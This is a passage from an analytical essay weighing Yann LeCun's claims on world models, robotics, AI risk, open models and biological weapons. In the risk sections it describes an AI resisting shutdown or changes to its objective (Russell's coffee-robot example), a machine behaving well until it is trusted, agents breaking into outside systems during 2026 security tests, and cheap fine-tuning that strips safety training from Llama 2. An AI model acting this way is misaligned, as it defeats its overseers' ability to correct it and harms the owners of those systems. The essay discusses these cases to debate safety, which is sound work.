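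*Frozen in a Frame* (2026) identifies another problem. Many JEPA world models learn to predict the representation of a single frame, which doesn't show how fast anything is moving. A photograph of a ball in mid-air looks the same whether the ball is rising or falling. The paper proposes representing position and motion separately, which also improved planning. Neither problem looks fatal, but both show that a network trained to keep what it can predict may still lose important information.

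### The models that generate

Meanwhile, the generative models LeCun told people to abandon have done well. In August 2025 Google DeepMind announced Genie 3, which turns a written description into a world a person can walk around in for a few minutes, generating each frame in response to their movements. The next month, Google DeepMind researchers reported that the company's video generator, Veo 3, could find routes through simple mazes and do many other visual tasks that nobody had trained it for. These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that generating video teaches a network little about the world.

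Generative models can support planning and practice too. Also in September 2025, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap at Google DeepMind described Dreamer 4, an agent that learned to mine diamonds in Minecraft by practising entirely inside a world model built from recordings of people playing. It seldom obtained a diamond, but doing so takes about 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Dreamer 4 combines reinforcement learning with a first stage that restores hidden patches of images, and LeCun had advised against relying on either.

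The two approaches overlap, since Dreamer 4 and Cosmos also compress each frame and make their predictions in the compressed form. But their compressed form has to hold enough to redraw the picture, while a JEPA's doesn't. Redrawing takes computing power but protects against losing something small and important, such as the robot. On present evidence, a planner can work without predicting pixels, as LeCun said, but he was wrong that models trained to produce them were a dead end.

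### Robots, cars and AMI Labs

LeCun often cites Moravec's paradox, the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation that chess and calculus are easy for computers but everyday physical skills are hard. He told Fridman that LLMs can pass the bar exam, but that no machine can learn to drive as quickly as a teenager or clear the dinner table like a ten-year-old. He predicted that robotics would make no significant progress until machines could learn world models for themselves.

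That now looks too strong. Many of the best robots use vision-language-action models, which start from a model trained on images and text and learn to output movements by copying human operators. In April 2025 the startup Physical Intelligence showed one of these, π0.5, tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had never been in. In the tests with the cup and box, a version of π0.5 succeeded 68% of the time with the cup and 36% with the box. The two-level JEPA planner did about as well with the cup and better with the box, after training on about 1/77 as much data, according to *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models*. The comparison is rough, because π0.5 got its instructions in words and the JEPA planner got a picture.

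A robot that can do all the housework is still some way off. When 1X began taking orders for Neo, a $20,000 home robot, in October 2025, it planned to have remote staff guide the robot through chores it hadn't been trained to do.

Automated driving has advanced further. Waymo's cars carry paying passengers in several American cities with nobody at the wheel, and had covered more than 100 million miles without a driver by July 2025. They operate only in areas the company has prepared for, so they fall short of level five, the industry's term for a car that can drive anywhere a person could. LeCun's point about the teenager also holds, since Waymo needed years of driving data and extensive engineering. But a machine can evidently become a useful driver without learning as efficiently as a person does.

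LeCun left Meta to work on his own approach. According to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), he told Mark Zuckerberg in November 2025 that he was leaving after 12 years at the company, and he raised a reported $1 billion for his startup. The startup, AMI Labs, announced the funding in March 2026. Its name comes from the term he prefers to artificial general intelligence, and *ami* is also French for friend.

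H-JEPA, which AMI researchers developed with colleagues at New York University and elsewhere, is the clearest public sign of what the company is working on. It addresses the problem LeCun called unsolved in 2024, using small models and mostly simulated worlds. AMI has not yet shown a robot that can clear a dinner table, and Zhang and colleagues list testing their planner on a physical robot as a next step.

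## Whether advanced AI threatens humanity, and whether models should be open

LeCun's design, objective-driven AI, is also central to his case against the people he calls doomers. He told Fridman that people can control such systems by writing safety conditions into their objectives. He also argued that superintelligence won't arrive suddenly and that intelligent machines won't want to dominate anyone.

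Most of his critics had answered these arguments before the interview. The computer scientist Stuart Russell did so in a Facebook thread with LeCun in 2019, and Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark did so at the Munk Debate in Toronto in June 2023. There are fewer direct replies to the interview. They include the LessWrong post *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun* and its comments, and part of episode 431 of the podcast, in June 2024, when Fridman discussed LeCun's views with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks superintelligent AI will almost certainly destroy humanity.

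### Gradual progress and AI police

According to LeCun, doomers imagine that someone will discover the secret of superintelligence, turn on a machine and lose control of it. He expects machines about as smart as a cat or a parrot to come first, and people to improve the guardrails as they make the machines smarter. He also expects many groups to build them, so that if one machine goes rogue, the others can stop it, which he describes as "my smart AI police against your rogue AI". He doubts anyone could get far ahead, because ideas spread quickly in the industry. Other groups reproduced AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, within three months.

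Fridman asked about an AI that could persuade anyone of anything. LeCun replied that it would have to get past each person's own AI assistant, which would be at least as smart and would treat the message as spam.

Progress since 2024 has come through a long series of releases, much as LeCun expected. Gradual progress gives people time to solve the problem, but it doesn't solve it for them. Bengio pointed out in 2019 that as agents become more powerful, they can cheat more easily and their mistakes do more harm, which leaves less time to react. The *Highlights* post also asks why LeCun ruled out AI that rapidly improves itself, which could make the later steps much faster than the early ones.

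The police argument assumes that the good AIs will stay good. LeCun had made the same argument in the 2019 thread. Bengio understood Russell to be worried there that the defensive machines could make things worse, because they would carry weapons and might have the wrong objectives. LeCun answered that they would be like police, not soldiers, with jurisdiction only over other AIs.

That describes how the police should act, but a machine with the wrong objective might not act that way. Many AIs might also provide few independent checks if most ran on the same few models, because they would tend to share the same faults.

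### The desire to dominate

LeCun said that a desire to dominate has to be hardwired. He said evolution built it into social species such as humans, baboons and wolves, but not into orangutans, which live mostly alone and are almost as smart as people. He argued that nobody has to build it into AI, and that companies have every incentive to make AI submissive. One commenter on the *Highlights* post looked up orangutans and concluded that they do seek power when their offspring's survival depends on it.

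Russell's reply to LeCun doesn't depend on what orangutans are like. It appears in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, a copy of the 2019 thread. Instrumental convergence is the idea that very different goals give a machine the same reasons to stay switched on and gain power. Russell imagined a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person nearby might switch it off first, with probability *p*, and the robot has a button that disables the person. If success is worth 1, its expected reward is

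1 − p if it leaves the person alone, and 1 if it presses the button.

The robot does better by pressing the button, however small *p* is, and nobody has given it any desire for power or survival.

LeCun answered that this would matter only if people were smart enough to build superintelligent machines but "ridiculously stupid" enough to leave out the safeguards. He compared leaving them out to building cars without brakes. In Russell's example, the safeguard would be a penalty *c* for disabling the person. Pressing the button would then be worth 1 − *c*, and the robot would leave the person alone whenever *c* is greater than *p*.

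That works for one button, but the robot could also lock the door or hide the switch. Tony Zador, a neuroscientist who took LeCun's side in the thread, unintentionally gave another example when he argued that an all-powerful robot wouldn't need to kill anyone because it could put a force field around its off switch. Russell replied that they were also trying to avoid a robot nobody can switch off.

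LeCun also argued that the robot has no reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee, though this doesn't help with open-ended jobs such as running a company. He said any machine can be physically attacked, just as a virus can kill a much smarter human, and that a second machine built only to stop the first would win if it had similar computing power. Above all, he said, people could change the objective when something went wrong, as Facebook had done several years earlier when it stopped maximising clicks.

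Russell thought the Facebook example proved his point, since the company had given the wrong objective to a system that reached billions of people. LeCun found the episode unremarkable, because Facebook had noticed the problem and fixed it. He suggested that they agreed on much: nobody can predict everything an objective will lead to, so people must be able to update it. They disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a very powerful system whose objective nobody could change.

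I think Russell has the stronger argument, because a machine has the same reason to stop people from changing its objective as to stop them from switching it off. If someone gives the coffee robot a new goal, it will fetch less coffee. LeCun said that people could directly modify a machine's firmware, but this assumes that the machine hasn't prevented them.

In 2026, AI agents from several companies broke into outside computer systems during security tests. LeCun said, "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do" (Forlini 2026: *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). He blamed the test environments, which he called leaky and horribly designed, and said the incidents were totally preventable.

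Better isolation would probably have prevented them, but they are still examples of what Russell was worried about, a machine doing what someone asked in a way that nobody wanted. Anthropic investigated the cases involving its own models and judged that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly, so the test environments were only part of the problem. In 2019 LeCun offered the reassurance that nobody would be stupid enough to leave out the safeguards, but by his own account some of the world's leading AI companies have since built terrible ones.

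### Guardrails and turbojets

LeCun gave Fridman two examples of guardrails: obey humans, and don't obey them if obeying would hurt other humans. Fridman joked that he had heard this somewhere before. The two rules closely resemble Asimov's laws of robotics, which LeCun had called impractical in 2019.

LeCun expected no mathematical proof that a system was safe, and he expected designers to sometimes get a guardrail wrong and have to correct it. He found the idea that a slight mistake would kill everyone "ridiculous". He compared AI to turbojets, two of which can carry a jetliner halfway around the world because engineers spent decades refining the design. He said that engine makers have no separate safety group, because a better turbojet is also a safer one, and that the same would be true of AI.

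The *Highlights* post argued that the analogy broke down in several ways. One commenter said they wouldn't get into a plane without knowing that someone had checked it for safety. Regulators do require such checks. For example, an engine's maker must show that the casing can contain a broken fan blade before the engine can carry passengers. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned and argued that AI companies should run like nuclear plants. Nuclear engineers learn from accidents too, but they build the containment first, because a single accident can do so much damage.

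The most detailed criticism of LeCun's guardrails addresses his 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. Byrnes (2023), in *LeCun's “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, examines what LeCun calls the intrinsic cost, a fixed module that takes in the state of the world and outputs a number for the machine's discomfort. The machine tries to keep this number low over the long run. LeCun suggested that the module might include pain, hunger (a low battery) and curiosity, along with pleasure in human company and in human joy.

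Byrnes, who works full-time on this kind of problem, argues that pain, hunger and curiosity would all push the machine to escape human control. For example, if people might decide not to recharge it, it would have a reason to make sure it never needs their permission.

The terms for kindness are harder to assess because LeCun described them in only a few phrases. Byrnes guessed at how they might work. People would label video frames according to whether the humans in them were happy, and a network would learn to predict the labels. Engineers would then freeze that network inside the machine. This could fail in two ways:

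- The network might give the wrong score to situations unlike anything in its training data.
- The machine might wrongly predict how a completely new plan would score.

Planning makes both problems worse, because the machine searches for whatever seems to score best, including plans that score well by mistake. Byrnes gives the example of a machine that might get a perfect score for kindness by strapping people to beds and keeping them on heroin, so that they constantly thank it.

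One commenter noted that the module would probably receive the machine's internal representation of the world rather than raw video. Byrnes agreed that this might lessen the first problem but didn't see why it would eliminate it. Another post, *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, proposes changes to LeCun's design that might meet the objections. Byrnes also thinks a solution probably exists, since human brains can produce kind people. He wants researchers to find it before they work on the rest of the design. Otherwise they might learn to build powerful, callous machines before anyone knows how to build friendly ones, and there would be no good AIs to serve as LeCun's police.

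The design is also hard to reconcile with correction by trial and error. LeCun wrote that the intrinsic cost must be immutable, even to changes from outside, to keep the machine from drifting towards bad behaviour. In 2019 he had insisted that people must be able to update objectives. Engineers could still fix the module in the next machine, as they would with an engine, but only if the current one's failure is survivable.

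Failures so far have been survivable, and companies learned from the 2026 incidents what was wrong with their models and test environments. This is good evidence that LeCun's method can work for today's systems. It is much weaker evidence for a machine that can plan around the people testing it, because such a machine, unlike a turbojet, would have a reason to behave well until they trusted it.

At the Munk Debate, LeCun suggested that there was no existential risk because people would solve the problem, while Bengio and Tegmark argued that people had to acknowledge the risk to solve it. The turbojet analogy supports Bengio and Tegmark. Engineers made jet engines safe because everyone accepted that they could blow up.

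### What LeCun conceded about LLMs

LeCun agreed with critics who say today's models can't be controlled: "they’re right. LLMs are not controllable." His reassurance was about objective-driven AI, which he expected to replace LLMs. But he told Fridman that getting all the parts of such a system to work together would take "at least a decade and probably much more". His estimate implies that people would be using AI they can't control until at least 2034.

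This didn't worry him in 2024, because he thought LLMs were too limited to be dangerous. The *Highlights* post's author wrote that LeCun's other views make more sense once one accepts that LLMs won't lead to superintelligence. That premise is much weaker now that LLMs can prove famous conjectures and work on their own for long periods. Someone who fully trusts LeCun's guardrails could still worry that LLMs will become dangerous before anything replaces them.

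When LeCun told Forlini that he had "zero concerns" about the 2026 incidents, he was relying on companies' ability to keep their models in secure environments. But in the same interview, he said that many AI labs lack a fundamental understanding of cybersecurity.

### Who controls what people read

LeCun was much more afraid of concentrated power. He expected AI assistants to handle almost everything people do online, including search, translation and the news. He argued that these assistants can't be unbiased, because people disagree about what counts as bias, and that a big company will always try to offend as few customers as possible. He therefore wanted many different assistants, just as democracies rely on many different news sources. Since only a few companies can afford to train a large model from scratch, he thought they should publish the weights so that everyone else can adapt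 them.

For example, LeCun said the French government would not accept three companies on the American west coast controlling its citizens' "digital diet". He also cited a founder of Infosys, the Indian technology company, who was paying to adapt Meta's Llama 2 to all 22 of India's official languages. A former colleague of his wanted to give people in Senegal medical information in local languages, because the country has so few doctors.

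LeCun predicted that the vast majority of AI systems would eventually run on open models. Open models have come close enough to closed ones to make this possible. In January 2025, four months after OpenAI released the first version of o1, DeepSeek published the weights of R1, which roughly matched o1 on mathematics and coding tests. DeepSeek is Chinese, as are the makers of many of the strongest open models since then. The most popular AI assistants are still closed, so the prediction has not come true yet.

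LeCun's plan depended on companies continuing to give away models that cost them billions, and Meta, where he worked at the time, has since become less committed to openness. In 2024 he explained that Meta could afford to give models away because it already had a huge user base to make money from and outside developers improved the models for free. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would need to be careful about what it chose to open source, and the company did not publish the weights of Muse Spark, the model it released in April 2026.

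China's strength in open models complicates his argument too. Chinese models often avoid subjects that their government censors, such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre, but other people can retrain an open model to change this. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity published a version of DeepSeek-R1 that it had retrained to answer questions on these subjects. This is what LeCun said openness was for, and only the developer could have done it with a closed model.

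People can also remove safety training in the same way. LeCun told Fridman that open systems could have a minimum set of guardrails that everyone would agree on. A commenter on the *Highlights* post asked how he intended to keep them in place. In 2023, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish removed most of the refusals from the largest version of Llama 2 for less than $200, as they reported in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*.

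Yampolskiy replied on episode 431 that open source had worked very well for tools, which many people could test and debug, but that AI was turning from a tool into an agent. He compared publishing such systems to giving weapons to psychopaths. Bengio has long supported open source, but in a July 2024 essay, *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, he argued that the risks will outweigh the benefits once models are capable enough to do serious damage.

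Keeping models closed doesn't make them safe either. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports a warning from the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning that AI companies have often not deployed safeguards on the models they use internally. LeCun is right that secrecy requires the public to trust a few companies. The case for secrecy depends on how much damage someone could do with an open model, and people most often cite biological weapons as the example.

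### Biological weapons

LeCun told Fridman that, according to a growing number of studies, an LLM doesn't help someone make a biological or chemical weapon if they already have a search engine and a library. He added that instructions are only a small part of the work. Even with precise instructions, he said, 50 experienced engineers would blow up a dozen rocket engines before they built one that worked.

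This was a fair summary of the evidence in March 2024. Two months earlier, the research institute RAND and OpenAI had each published a study that found no statistically significant advantage from using an LLM. The case of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo also supports his point about the difficulty, since its attempts at biological attacks in the 1990s failed even though it had plenty of money and trained scientists. But he was wrong that not even countries had used such weapons, because Japan used them in China during the Second World War.

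The models have improved a lot since then. *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting et al., 2025) measured practical knowledge of laboratory problems, the kind that LeCun said LLMs lack. Expert virologists with internet access scored about 22% on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 scored about 44%. In May 2025 Anthropic added stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would meaningfully help with such weapons. OpenAI took similar precautions with its ChatGPT agent two months later.

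The best experiment on whether LLMs help people do laboratory work, rather than just answer questions about it, favours LeCun. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks, some with LLMs and some with only the internet. About 5% of the LLM group and 7% of the internet group completed the core tasks, a difference that could easily be chance. The LLM group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, but those differences could also be chance. The trial tested beginners using models from mid-2025, so it can't show how much today's models would help someone with training.

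LeCun also argued that bad people won't have better technology than good people, so good AI will hold off bad AI. This is plausible for propaganda and spam but much less so for a disease, because an attacker needs to succeed only once, while the defenders may need months to make and distribute a vaccine even if AI designs it in a day. Bengio had made a related point in 2019, when he asked how anyone could guarantee that no single person would act stupidly or greedily.

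The lag between closed and open models therefore matters a great deal. If a closed model turns out to be dangerous, its developer can block requests, ban users or withdraw it. An open model may have the same dangerous capabilities a few months later, and nobody can withdraw it once people have downloaded it.

Developers can make this less likely by leaving dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this on small models in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). Their models resisted far more retraining than models with earlier kinds of safeguards, and did about as well on unrelated tasks. But they could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in the prompt.
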